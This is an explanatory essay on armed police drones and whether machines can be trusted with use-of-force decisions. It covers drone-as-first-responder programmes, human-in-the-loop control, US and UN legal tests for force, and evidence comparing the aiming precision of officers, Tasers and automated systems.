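# Can machines be trusted with the judgement calls in police use of force by drone?

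## What is an armed police drone, and what is the argument about?

An armed police drone is an unmanned police aircraft carrying anything meant to hurt, incapacitate or kill a person. The weapon may be lethal, such as an explosive charge, or less-lethal, such as a Taser, pepper spray or rubber bullets. Less-lethal weapons are meant to stop a person without killing, though any of them can kill. A loudspeaker that plays recorded warnings does not make a drone armed. *Regulating Police Robots*, by the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes a harder case, a drone attachment that emits five bangs of 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun shot. The vendor sells it as a "sound distraction system", but a drone carrying it is armed if the noise is meant to incapacitate.

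Armed police robots of any kind are still rare. The dispute is mostly about future use, and in particular about whether a machine should decide to use force. Drones can already fly themselves and software can help aim a weapon, but many people hold that this decision must stay with a person.

### What police drones do today

Ordinary police drones carry cameras. For some years, officers have flown them manually over crash scenes and in searches for missing people. In newer drone as first responder (DFR) programmes, a camera drone flies from a fixed dock to an emergency call, often arriving before officers do. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023), a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the aim as giving people real-time awareness of the scene while they are on their way to it. Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first programme in 2018, flying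 drones from the roof of their headquarters.

Dallas launched its drone as first responder program on 20 May 2026. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes how it handles a 911 call. The drone pilots, experienced police officers in the department's real-time crime centre, watch calls come in on the dispatch system and choose which ones merit a flight. The drones are kept in eight docks on fire station roofs, and each covers a radius of two miles. They can launch with no one at the dock. At a demonstration that Government Technology covered, one took off on its own and flew nearly a mile and a half to police headquarters. In the Federal Aviation Administration's *Drone Debrief*, a retired officer from Campbell, California, said his city's drones follow a pre-programmed route to the call. In Dallas, once the drone is overhead, the pilot zooms in, describes the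 scene by radio to the officers still driving, and can send them a link to the video.

In one Dallas case, a caller reported an angry man waving a gun in the street. The drone pilot saw that the man had a mobile phone in his right hand and nothing in his left, and officers in the patrol cars switched off their sirens. Sergeant Yancy Graves, who runs the drone programme, says that his pilots "don't make decisions. They give information."

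Programmes differ in how much they automate. In Dallas a pilot chooses each flight, whereas DroneXL's trade-press guide, *Drone as First Responder (DFR)*, describes docks that launch drones automatically in response to 911 calls. In Fresno, California, a suitably trained pilot can operate several drones at once, according to Fenley's *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*.

Much police drone work is routine. Dallas pilots flew 2,083 missions in roughly the first eleven weeks, and vehicle collisions were among the most common reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of these programmes, cites an analysis of Chula Vista's flights that found many were for low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music.

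Departments often value drones most for saving officers a trip. Fresno says that drones settled about 20% of the calls they helped with before any officer arrived. A Cincinnati police official put her city's figure at 21%, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, an account of a conference session that a drone maker sponsored. A former officer in Pearland, Texas, told the FAA that the figure there was 24% to 25%. These are the departments' own counts, but they agree fairly well.

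Claims about speed vary more. In Chula Vista's records, which Isaacs and colleagues cite, drones average 3.9 minutes on life-threatening calls and ground units average 6.3 minutes. Axon, which makes the Taser, says in a 2026 press release that drones from its partner Skydio arrive first on roughly 80% of the calls they fly to. Reyes reported in *'Keep our community safe'* that Orlando's police chief gave a figure of 43% for reported crime scenes in his city. Axon's figure is best read as a sales claim until someone outside the company has checked it.

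US aviation rules held back drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programmes for years. A drone pilot must normally keep the aircraft in sight, so a department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly one across a city from a desk. The FAA granted 976 waivers for DFR programmes between 2018 and April 2025, then simplified the process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), citing records, found that over 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained waivers under the new process by February 2026. That number overstates how many programmes are running, because it includes fire and emergency agencies and some waiver holders have not launched a programme.

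Drone programs have kept growing all the same. Cincinnati went from nine docked drones in July 2025 to 25 in March 2026, enough to cover about 90% of the city. Tucson, Arizona, launched a program in December 2026 and expects its drones to arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). Axon, the leading maker of police stun weapons, says that more than 28 million Americans now live within two miles of a Skydio dock. It also announced a further $1.2 billion investment in Skydio and will be the sole distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada.

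### Flying, aiming and deciding

An armed drone has three tasks, and a person or a machine can do each of them.

Flying covers take-off, the route, hovering and following. Aiming means keeping the weapon on a target that someone or something has already chosen, and correcting for distance and movement. Deciding means determining whether force is justified in the situation, against whom, how much, and when to begin and stop. The ability to decide these things is usually called judgement. Choosing the target is part of deciding, though on a screen it may look like part of aiming.

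Isaacs and colleagues describe a spectrum of automation that runs from full remote control, through robots that avoid collisions by themselves while a person steers, to robots that patrol without supervision. They add that the same robot can be more automated for some tasks than for others.

Flying is the most automated part of police drone work. Orlando's drones can lock onto map coordinates or follow a chosen vehicle automatically, while the pilot sits at a desk with a mouse and keyboard or a games controller.

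Even simple hardware can improve aim, and software can improve it further. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, a law-review article on American policing, quotes an observation about armed ground robots that a weapon on a stable mount does not shift with the shooter's breath or heartbeat, and most shooting errors disappear. When Axon announced plans for a Taser drone in 2022, it said that targeting algorithms would help operators aim but that an authorised person would make "all use-of-force decisions".

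A drone that combined today's automatic flight with that kind of aiming would automate two tasks and leave a third to a human. Sinclair describes a similar drone, which an officer launches from the boot of her car when she arrives at a domestic violence call. The drone automatically keeps the best distance from her, while a second officer at the station watches the video and controls whatever tools it carries. Sinclair calls this semi-autonomous, and he draws the important line at the point where a person or machine would use armed force.

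The separation helps prevent the common mistake of treating good aim as evidence of good judgement. Precision is how reliably a weapon hits only its chosen target. If the Dallas drone had carried a Taser and had hit the man with the phone in the chest with both probes, exactly as aimed, its precision would have been perfect, but the force would still have been wrong.

### In the loop, on the loop, and autonomous weapons

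Most police drones have a remote operator, a person who controls or supervises the aircraft from away from the scene. How much the operator decides can vary widely. The standard terms for this come from military writing, where the "loop" is the cycle of observing a situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting.

A system with a human in the loop cannot use force until a person approves that particular use. The bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016 was such a system, because officers steered it and set off the explosive themselves.

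With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Orlando's vehicle-following feature works roughly this way, but it controls only the drone's flight. A hypothetical armed version would classify someone as a gunman and fire a Taser unless the supervising officer cancelled within five seconds.

Bode and Huelss, following the human-rights lawyer Christof Heyns, define an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". A police example, again imaginary, would be a drone in a school corridor that launches at the sound of shots, identifies someone as the shooter, and fires with no officer watching. Some unarmed security robots already patrol without supervision, so only the weapon and the permission to use it are missing.

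If the person does nothing, a drone with a human in the loop will not fire, but a drone with a human on the loop will. The supervised Taser drone therefore also meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, even though a person can stop it from firing. How much protection this provides depends on whether the person can intervene in time.

The armed police drones that companies have proposed or police have used so far have been described as under human control. Axon's plan was described this way, as were the armed ground robots that San Francisco briefly approved in 2022. In UVA Today's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime*, the law professor Ashley Deeks explained that the robots were not autonomous and that officers would operate them from a distance.

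The largest known case is in Haiti, where security forces working with a private military company have attacked gangs with small explosive-carrying drones since March 2025. The drones send live video to operators who control the strikes remotely, according to Human Rights Watch findings reported by Caribbeanet Roundup. By March 2026 the strikes had killed over 1,200 people, including 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to a Human Rights Watch count reported in Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026). Human Rights Watch says that the strikes appear unlawful and that some look like deliberate extrajudicial killings, in a statement reprinted by Small Wars Journal (2026).

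Haiti's campaign is closer to armed conflict than to ordinary policing, and none of these descriptions comes from a technical inspection of the systems. Still, if the descriptions are accurate, people controlled the drones with the worst record so far.

### The argument in steps

The common case for keeping a person in charge draws on several writers. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor who expects some future police robots to use force on people, says in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions* that the law on police force "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats". Heyns, in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, finds stronger reasons for concern about fully autonomous weapons in policing than in war. Police have a duty to protect the public, he argues, and the judgements that human rights law demands of them call for more personal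 involvement. Set out in order, with the later question that tests each step, the argument runs:

1. Automated systems hit a chosen target more precisely than people do with the same weapon. The test is "Are automated systems more precise than people with the same weapon?"
2. Lawful force needs judgement as well as precision. "What must be judged before police may use force?" sets out what that judgement involves.
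3. Machines lack this judgement. "Can present AI systems tell a threat from a harmless situation?" tests the claim for today's systems, and "Is the lack of judgement a fault to be fixed or a limit of principle?" tests it for any later ones.
4. So a person must make each decision to use force. "What does a human in the loop add, and when does it fail?" and "Is it enough that a person makes every decision to use force?" test this conclusion.

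The claim about precision is a concession that explains why anyone would want the machine. The conclusion would still hold if machines aimed badly.

The conclusion also assumes something the list leaves out, that people have the judgement machines lack and can exercise it through a video link. Isaacs and colleagues report that supporters of armed robots expect officers to judge better when they are not afraid for their own lives. Critics fear that operators will use force more readily against someone they see on a screen. "How well do people judge, at the scene and at a screen?" examines the evidence.

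Sinclair accepts the worry about machine judgement but not the whole conclusion. He would limit more autonomous machines to less lethal weapons. He would keep purely lethal weapons off autonomous police robots, but he thinks it is probably reasonable for such a robot to use less-lethal force when it works alongside an officer. On that view, whether a person must approve each use of force depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

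## What must be judged before police may use force?

The claim that machines lack judgement is hard to test without dividing judgement into specific decisions. The legal rules on police force help because each requires someone to make a decision. US constitutional law and the United Nations standards differ in wording and strictness, but most of what they require involves the same eight decisions.

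### The American tests

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and courts treat force during a stop or arrest as a kind of seizure. The leading case is *Graham v. Connor* (1989), and the judgment on FindLaw gives the facts according to Graham's evidence. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car. Graham got out, ran round it twice and briefly passed out on the kerb. One of the back-up officers decided that he was drunk. The officers handcuffed him, shoved his face against the bonnet and threw him headfirst into a police car. He suffered a broken foot and an injured shoulder during the encounter. The first officer later learned that nothing had happened in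 the shop.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether this force was excessive. It laid down the test and sent the case back. Force must be "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight, and the officer's motives do not count. Courts look at three factors in particular:

- how severe the suspected crime is
- whether the person poses an immediate threat to the officers or to others
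- whether the person is actively resisting arrest or trying to flee.

FLETC's *Part II*, training material from the US government's police training centres, compares these factors to an incomplete checklist of possible reasons for force, some of which may not apply in a given case. The Court warned that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". Juries sometimes get a longer list. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for federal courts in the western states, *Particular Rights—Fourth Amendment—Unreasonable Seizure of Person—Excessive Force*, adds how much time the officer had, how the amount of force compared with the need for it, and whether the officer tried to limit the force.

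In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter rule for deadly force against someone who is running away. One night in 1974, Edward Garner, aged 15, broke into a Memphis house and took a purse and ten dollars. Elton Hymon, a police officer, answered the call and saw him run across the back garden to a six-foot fence. Hymon could see Garner's face and hands by torchlight, saw no sign of a weapon, and was "reasonably sure" that he was unarmed. He called on Garner to halt, and when Garner began to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head.

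The U.S. Supreme Court held that the shot was unconstitutional, although Tennessee law allowed it. An officer may use deadly force to stop an escape only when nothing less would stop it, and only with probable cause (solid factual grounds) for thinking there is a significant danger that the suspect will kill or badly injure someone, whether police or public. The officer must also give a warning where feasible.

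Justice O'Connor (1985), in her dissent in *Tennessee v. Garner*, read the same evidence differently. Hymon had testified that he had no idea what was in the hand he could not see. She also complained that the majority gave police no guidance on which objects justify deadly force, from guns and knives to baseball bats and rope. The majority replied that police already make equally difficult judgements in equally uncertain conditions. That is true, but it means the rule leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever applies it.

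The decision-maker must consider what happened before the officer perceived a threat. Some lower courts had considered only the moment of the threat, an approach the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. His head was above the roof and he could not see inside the car. He fired twice and killed Barnes. The lower courts had examined only the two seconds between the jump and the first shot.

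The U.S. Supreme Court said that the inquiry into a use of force "has no time limit". The moment of the shot will often matter most, but earlier events can show why a reasonable officer would see an ambiguous movement as threatening or harmless. The justices did not rule on the shooting, or on whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car.

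The legal question covers everything the officer knew, including the reason for the stop and what the two people had already said to each other. An automated system that classifies what is on the screen at one moment would apply a narrower test, much like the one the Court rejected.

### The United Nations standard

The main international text is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. Human rights bodies rely on it widely, although it is not a treaty and does not bind states by itself. Its requirements fall under four headings.

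Necessity requires police to try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and to use force only if other means are ineffective or hold no promise of working. Proportionality requires the force to match the seriousness of the offence and the lawful aim. The Principles restrict firearms further. Police may fire at people only in a few situations, chiefly to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

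Precaution concerns what happens before the encounter. The Principles do not use it as a heading, but they tell governments to train officers and equip them with a range of weapons, so that a gun is not the only choice, and with shields, helmets and other protection that reduce the need for weapons of any kind. Officers must identify themselves as police, warn clearly that they intend to fire, and give the person enough time to respond. They may skip the warning if it would put them at undue risk, endanger others, or plainly be pointless.

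The main difference from US law is that the UN text comes much closer to requiring the least harmful choice that would have worked. American courts generally ask only whether the officer's choice was reasonable. Later UN guidance, covered in "What do laws, police policies and companies require?", deals directly with remote and autonomous weapons.

### Eight separate judgements

The table combines the two bodies of law. The last column shows whether each judgement is mostly about facts, someone's intentions, or values (how much one harm should count against another).

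| Judgement | Where the law raises it | Mostly about |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this person? | Severity of the suspected crime (*Graham*) | Facts |
| What are they holding? | Threat with a weapon (*Garner*) | Facts |
| What do they intend? | Resistance or flight (*Graham*); earlier events (*Barnes*) | Intentions |
| How imminent is the danger? | Immediate threat (*Graham*); imminent threat (UN) | Facts and intentions |
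| What else could work? | Necessity and warning (*Garner*, UN) | Facts, and partly values |
| Who else is at risk? | Threat to others (*Graham*, *Garner*, *Barnes*, Ninth Circuit, UN) | Facts |
| How much force? | Proportionality (UN); need against amount (Ninth Circuit) | Values |
| When should it stop? | Changing circumstances (Ninth Circuit); restraint (UN) | All three |

An invented example shows how the judgements differ in practice. At nine in the evening, a caller reports a man with a gun outside a shop. A police drone with a camera, a loudspeaker and a Taser arrives in two minutes, when the nearest patrol car is still four minutes away. The man is standing by the door with a dark object in his right hand. He is told over the loudspeaker to put it down, and he does not answer. A person or a machine must now decide whether to fire the Taser.

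**Who is he?** The man on camera could be a robber, a customer, the shop's security guard or an off-duty police officer. He may not be the man the caller meant. Carrying a gun openly is legal in many US states, so even an accurate report might not describe a crime. These are all questions of fact, but the video alone won't be enough to answer most of them.

**What is he holding?** Better equipment helps most with this judgement. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case in Chula Vista in which a drone operator, answering a report of a man waving a gun, saw that it was a lighter and told the officers on their way. A drone can move to see a hidden hand, which Hymon could not easily do in a dark garden. But identifying the object does not settle how dangerous it is. A baseball bat is more threatening in the hand of a man who has just smashed a window than outside a sports shop.

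**What does he intend?** His silence reveals very little. He may be defying the police, or he may be deaf, wearing earphones, unable to understand English or too frightened to move. He may be ill, as Graham was when an officer thought he was drunk. A sharper picture of his hand would not show which explanation is right. Earlier events can completely change what his silence suggests. It looks ominous if he threatened the cashier ten minutes ago, but not if the caller adds that he has been standing there for half an hour and seems to be waiting for a lift.

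**How imminent is the danger?** His arm is by his side. Judging imminence means predicting what he will do in the next few seconds, based on the answers about the object and his intentions. It also requires a value judgement. Suppose the best estimate is a 70% chance that the object is a gun and a 5% chance that he will use it before the patrol car arrives. Even if those numbers are accurate, someone has to decide whether 5% is enough to justify shooting him with a Taser, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

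**What could work besides force?** The drone could repeat the warning in Spanish, turn on a light, or keep watching. A dispatcher could phone the shop and ask the staff to lock the door. Whether any of these would work is an uncertain question of fact, but deciding whether people nearby should bear some extra risk while the police try them is a value judgement. The UN standard would require the police to try any option with a real prospect of success, while an American court might accept force a little sooner.

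**Who else is at risk?** Three people are standing at a bus stop and there may be others inside the shop. Either the man or the police might endanger them. The Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that the appeals court in *Garner* relied on, allows deadly force in an arrest only if the officer believes that it creates no substantial risk to innocent people. Felix fired into a car that he could not see into, so he could not easily know who else he might hit.

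**How much force?** A Taser is less likely to kill than a gun, but a person stunned by one can fall and hit their head. A drone may improve the choice of force. Isaacs and colleagues note that officers facing an armed person often can't use a Taser because they would have to come too close, whereas someone operating a robot from a safe distance could. Choosing how much force to use is still a value judgement, because it means weighing injury to the person against danger to others.

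**When should force stop?** If the man falls and the object slides away, there is no longer a reason to use force. If he falls on top of it and his hand moves underneath him, he may be reaching for a gun or reacting to the pain. Whoever is deciding has to go through most of the list again, with less time and a worse view. The UN Principles also require medical help for an injured person as soon as possible, which a drone cannot give.

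More sensors and better recognition should help with the facts on this list. They help less with intentions, where the evidence is often ambiguous even to someone who sees and hears everything. They don't help with value judgements, but some of those can be made before the encounter. In *Garner* the U.S. Supreme Court settled one for every officer in the country when it wrote that "it is not better that all felony suspects die than that they escape." A police department could likewise fix some thresholds in a written policy. But *Graham* and *Barnes* also require attention to the particular case, which policy writers cannot fully foresee.

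### What changes when no officer is in danger

Much police force is justified as defence of the officer. The officer's safety appears in the second *Graham* factor, in the *Garner* rule and in the UN list of reasons for firing a gun. A drone has no life to defend, and its remote operator is not at the scene. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* makes the same point about frisking people for weapons, which police may do for their own safety.

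Isaacs and colleagues distinguish legal rules that constrain police from rules that empower them. Constraining rules, such as limits on how long a stop may last, protect the public from harms that are just as bad when a robot inflicts them, so there is a strong case for applying them to robots too. Empowering rules give officers latitude partly because officers face danger and must make split-second decisions under stress. This reason is much weaker for someone operating a robot from a distance. Police may be justified in using force against a person who fires at officers, but firing at a robot "hardly justifies" it.

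Suppose the man outside the shop raises the object and points it at the drone. An officer in the drone's place might reasonably fear for her life and shoot. The drone's operator risks only equipment, so he can back the drone away and look for another ten seconds. If the object turns out to be a phone the man was using to film the drone, nobody is hurt. The exception to the duty to warn for cases where a warning would put an officer at risk also largely disappears, because the drone can give the warning through a loudspeaker.

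The case for using force to prevent an escape also weakens. Hymon said he fired because the area beyond the fence was dark and he could not have climbed over in heavy boots and equipment. A drone with a thermal camera could have followed Garner. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned an early version of this argument, that better ways to catch people make deadly force less reasonable, but it knew of no data to test it. The Court did accept that technology can change what a rule means. The old rule allowing deadly force against any fleeing felon dated from a time when such force usually meant a hand-to-hand struggle that also endangered the officer. The same rule had much harsher results once police carried handguns and could kill from a distance, and an armed drone would increase that distance.

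None of this rules out all force by drone. In *Graham*, resistance and flight are factors separate from the threat a person poses, so an American court could accept some less-lethal force against a person who endangers nobody but refuses arrest. *Governing* reports that police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot in 2024 to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. The case for a Taser drone is weaker if no officer is close enough to handcuff the person when the shock ends, because the force may then achieve nothing.

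The strongest reply is that other people can still be in danger. These rules all protect "others" as well as officers, and a hostage or a bystander is no safer because the police sent a machine. If the man outside the shop turns towards the bus stop and takes aim, the drone may be the only thing that can stop him, and someone could die if it backs away to look for longer. The argument from self-defence has little bearing on such a case. Axon presented its Taser drone as an answer to mass shootings, where this reply is most persuasive.

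The reply supports force only when the danger to others is real and close, so judging the man's intentions correctly matters more. When the risk to others is unclear, an officer at the scene can sometimes cite the risk to herself as a reason for force, but a remote operator cannot. "How well do people judge, at the scene and at a screen?" considers Christian Enemark's work on the ethics of remote officers.

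Officers can also count as the "others" in danger. The patrol car is still on its way, and its crew will be at risk if they walk up to an armed man. That may justify using the drone's weapon before they arrive, but only if they have to approach him at once. If they can stop round the corner while the drone watches, the police can postpone or avoid that danger. Dallas police faced a harder version of this choice in 2016, when they sent in the robot carrying the explosive after negotiations with the gunman failed. A grand jury later found the killing justified.

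## Are automated systems more precise than people with the same weapon?

An automated system could very probably hit a chosen target more often than a police officer does with the same weapon, mainly because officers often miss. The evidence is indirect, because the records on officers come from real encounters, while the evidence on machines comes mostly from races and military equipment.

### How often police hit what they shoot at

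A hit rate is normally the share of shots that strike the person the officer meant to hit, but in some reports it is the share of incidents in which at least one shot does. An officer who fires four times in one incident and hits once has a hit rate of 25% by shots and 100% by incident, so the two kinds of figure aren't comparable.

Donner and Popovich (2019), in *Hitting (or missing) the mark*, studied Dallas police shootings between 2003 and 2017 in which one officer fired at one suspect, so there was little doubt about whose bullets hit. The sample was 149 shootings, according to The Tactical Wire's *Editor's Notebook* (2023). Officers hit with about 35% of their shots. A police trainer who writes at Active Response Training was surprised that the rate was so high, because the earlier studies he had seen gave rates between 12% and 20%. John Buol's summary of the Dallas paper, *Field Shooting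 Accuracy Study*, gives yearly rates from 22% to 52% for large departments. Donner and Popovich ask whether 50% is perhaps "the best society can expect", given how chaotic police shootings are.

New York's record is no better. In a 2008 evaluation requested by the city's police commissioner, the non-profit research organisation RAND found that officers' hit rate between 1998 and 2006 averaged 18% in gunfights and 30% when the other person did not shoot back. The hit rate was 37% at seven yards or less and 23% at longer range. The yearly counts for 1999 to 2006 total 467 incidents in which officers fired to defend themselves or others, which is a fair number of cases, but the data are now about twenty years old.

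Fear probably explains some of the gap between 18% and 30%, but it may not explain all of it, because a person who shoots back may also be moving, behind cover or further away. Officers in gunfights also fired more, an average of 7.6 rounds each compared with 3.5.

To pass the same department's range test, recruits had to hit stationary targets from fixed positions with at least 78% of their shots. Those who passed went on to hit with less than a third of their shots on the street. The accuracy of machines could drop similarly in police use, and nearly all the evidence about it comes from conditions more like the range than the street.

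Equipment also affects precision. New York gave its officers pistols with a 12-pound trigger pull, instead of the factory's 5 to 5.5 pounds, to reduce unintentional shots. A heavy trigger is harder to pull without moving the gun, so the change probably made officers less accurate. Even so, 26 of the department's 126 firearm incidents in 2006 were accidental discharges. About a quarter of accidental discharges happened while an officer was struggling with someone, and a drone that stays out of reach would avoid such struggles.

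Missed shots sometimes hit other people. Active Response Training mentions a six-year-old boy whom officers killed when they missed their target. It also describes the death of Sergeant Ron Helus, who went into a California bar to stop a mass shooting. A highway patrol officer who had gone in with him fired the rifle shot that killed him.

### How often Tasers fail

Axon's proposed drone would have carried a Taser rather than a gun, so the Taser's record matters at least as much as a gun's. A Taser shoots two barbed darts on thin wires, and the current between them locks the person's muscles for a few seconds. Police departments usually record whether the Taser stopped the person, which is a stricter measure than whether the darts hit.

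For *When Tasers Fail* (2019), Gilbert, Caputo and Hing asked police in the 20 largest American cities for their records and received usable data from 12. Officers rated Tasers effective between 54.7% of the time, in Indianapolis, and 79.5%, in El Paso. Seven of the 12 departments were below 70%. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said in 2015 that Tasers subdued people "80 to 95 percent" of the time.

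Some of the variation comes from how departments count. Los Angeles counted every trigger pull, while New York counted each officer's Taser once. If an officer fires three times and only the third shock works, Los Angeles would record a success rate of 33% and New York 100%. Comparisons within one city are more reliable. In Houston, where APM Reports (2019) analysed more than 4,700 incidents, the rate fell from 75% to 69% when the department changed to newer models. The LAPD's *2022 Use of Force Year-End Review* lists 432 Taser activations, of which 219 (51%) were effective.

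Axon objects that the police databases may leave out people who gave in at the sight of the Taser, and argues that these cases should count as successes. That is a fair point about how useful the weapon is, but it doesn't change how often the weapon works once an officer fires it.

Gilbert and colleagues describe several reasons a Taser can fail. One dart may miss. Each dart has to come within about an inch of the skin, and a heavy coat or loose clothing can prevent this. The darts must also land at least a foot apart so that the current passes through enough muscle. They spread as they fly, so an officer who fires from too close gets too little spread, and data from some cities show that police most often fire from within seven feet. The person may also pull out a dart or break a wire. Axon also weakened the shock by roughly halving the electrical charge in the models that followed the popular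 X26.

Tasers are also less reliable when the target is too far away. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by former members of the company's ethics board and New York University's Policing Project, puts the maximum range of the Taser 7 at 25 feet. Officers usually have to be closer than that to hit reliably. Axon has since released the Taser 10, which it says reaches 45 feet and fires its probes one at a time, so distance no longer determines how far apart they land. All the failure rates above come from older models.

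Better aim would solve only some of these problems. A drone that kept the right distance and placed both darts well would avoid misses and poor spread, but it would still fail to stop some people because of a thick coat, a broken wire or a weak shock. Barrett (2022) reports in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* that Smith himself suggested the drone could ram the attacker if the darts did not work.

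A Taser that fails can be worse than no Taser. Gilbert and colleagues found 258 cases between 2015 and 2017 in which police shot and killed someone after a Taser failed. In 106 of these cases, the person became more violent after the shock.

In March 2016, two officers in Burlington, Vermont, found Phil Grenon, a 76-year-old man with a long history of mental illness, at his door with a knife in each hand. As he stepped forward to slam the door, one officer fired a Taser. At least one dart seems to have missed or caught on the door, and the shock had no effect. Grenon was then alone in his flat, where he could hurt nobody but himself. The police waited almost four hours before they went in and found him hiding in the shower, silent and still holding the knives. A Taser failed again, and an officer shot him dead. A machine might have placed the darts better, but better aim would not have settled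 whether to go in at all, which was probably the most important decision of the evening.

### How well machines aim and fly

Several armies have bought rifle sights that track a target by camera and delay the shot until the rifle is lined up with it. Similar technology has moved closer to police work. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed remote-controlled guns at two places in the West Bank. The guns use software to track targets and fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Manufacturers advertise large gains in accuracy from such systems, but their figures are weaker evidence than the Dallas and New York records, which cover shots at real people who were often moving.

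Drone races offer a more open comparison between machines and skilled people. Swift, a drone that Kaufmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, flew itself using an onboard camera and computer. It raced three human champions round a course of seven gates, won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Most of its losses came from hitting a gate or the other drone. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi, this time at an event run by outside organisers.

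Much of the machine's advantage comes from reacting faster. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, while expert pilots took about 220. Someone running at five metres a second covers about 20 centimetres in 40 milliseconds and more than a metre in 220, which is enough to turn a hit into a miss. A machine also has no fear or trembling hands, so being shot at should not make it shoot worse or fire more rounds.

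These are good reasons to expect better aim, but the races tested flying, and neither drone carried a weapon. The gates stood still, the drones had trained for the course, and nobody stood behind a gate who could be hurt by a miss. Kaufmann and colleagues also warned that Swift could fail if its surroundings looked different from those in its training. A police drone would encounter new streets, lighting and weather on nearly every call.

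A stable mount is also less of an advantage for a drone than for Sinclair's ground robots, because wind and the recoil of its own weapon move the drone. Friedman and colleagues list mechanical failure, operator error and bad weather among the possible causes of a stray Taser shot from a drone. They wanted operators to learn to allow for wind, obstacles and bystanders.

The ethics board would have required proof of precision before any trial. It asked for high accuracy in different weather conditions and for controls against misfires and targeting errors, though it declined to set exact benchmarks. It also wanted a public, independent audit of any AI that helped to aim the Taser, to check for racial and other bias. Bias matters even after someone has chosen the target, because software that follows some people less reliably than others will miss them more often and endanger whoever is standing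 near them.

There is no well-known independent test of a weapon fired from a police drone at a moving person among bystanders. A useful test would compare the drone with trained officers using the same weapon, at the same distances and in the same weather, and the published results would include misses as well as hits. It is reasonable to expect an armed police drone to be more precise than an officer, but this remains unconfirmed until someone runs such a test.

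### What better aim does to mistakes

Suppose that the expectation is right. Better aim then makes every decision to fire more effective, including the wrong ones. For single shots the relation is simple:

wrongful hits on chosen targets = number of wrongly chosen targets × hit rate

Suppose police fire 1,000 single shots, each at a different person, and 100 of those people are the wrong target, perhaps because they were holding a phone. Suppose also that 2% of missed shots hit a bystander. The first column uses the Dallas hit rate. The 95% figure and the other inputs are invented.

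| | Hit rate 35% | Hit rate 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly chosen people hit | 315 | 855 |
| Wrongly chosen people hit | 35 | 95 |
| Shots that miss | 650 | 50 |
| Bystanders hit by those misses | 13 | 1 |
| Total people hit by mistake | 48 | 96 |

Better aim reduces the number of bystanders hit from 13 to one. But of the 100 people wrongly chosen as targets, it increases the number hit from 35 to 95, so the total number of people hit by mistake doubles. Bad judgement therefore does more harm when aim is more precise. To keep the number of wrongly chosen people hit at 35, the police would have to cut their wrong choices from 100 to about 37.

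Better aim reduces the total number of people wrongly hit if a missed shot is more likely to hit a bystander than the chosen target is to be the wrong person. In the illustration those chances are 2% and 10%, so better aim raises the total. In a crowded station, with a gunman whom everyone can see firing, the first chance might be 20% and the second close to zero. Better aim would then protect almost everyone who might be wrongly hit. It helps most where the target is obvious and the surroundings are crowded.

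Police often use force in situations that are much less clear. In New York in 2024, 14% of force incidents involved people in mental or emotional distress, according to police department figures reported by Amsterdam News (2026). In Los Angeles in 2022, officers believed the person was in a mental health crisis in 28% of the incidents that the LAPD review covers. Force was not necessarily wrong in these cases, but people in such a state may fail to obey an order for reasons unrelated to hostility, which may also explain Grenon's silence.

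The figure of 2.7 applies to single shots, but officers with guns usually fire more than once. If an officer fires four times at someone, with an independent 35% chance of hitting each time, there is an 82% chance that at least one bullet hits. A machine that fired once, with a 95% chance of hitting, would raise a wrongly chosen person's risk of being hit by only about a sixth, and would cause fewer wounds on average (0.95 compared with 1.4). Tasers start from a success rate higher than 35%. If that rate rose from 55% to 95%, a wrongly chosen person would be about 1.7 times as likely to be stopped.

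The harm from a mistake also depends on the weapon. If a drone can use a Taser where an officer would have needed a gun, a person whom the police wrongly take for a gunman is more likely to survive. Friedman and colleagues considered this the most persuasive use for a Taser drone. The better chance of survival could outweigh a larger number of wrongful hits, since most people who receive a Taser shock suffer minor injuries or none.

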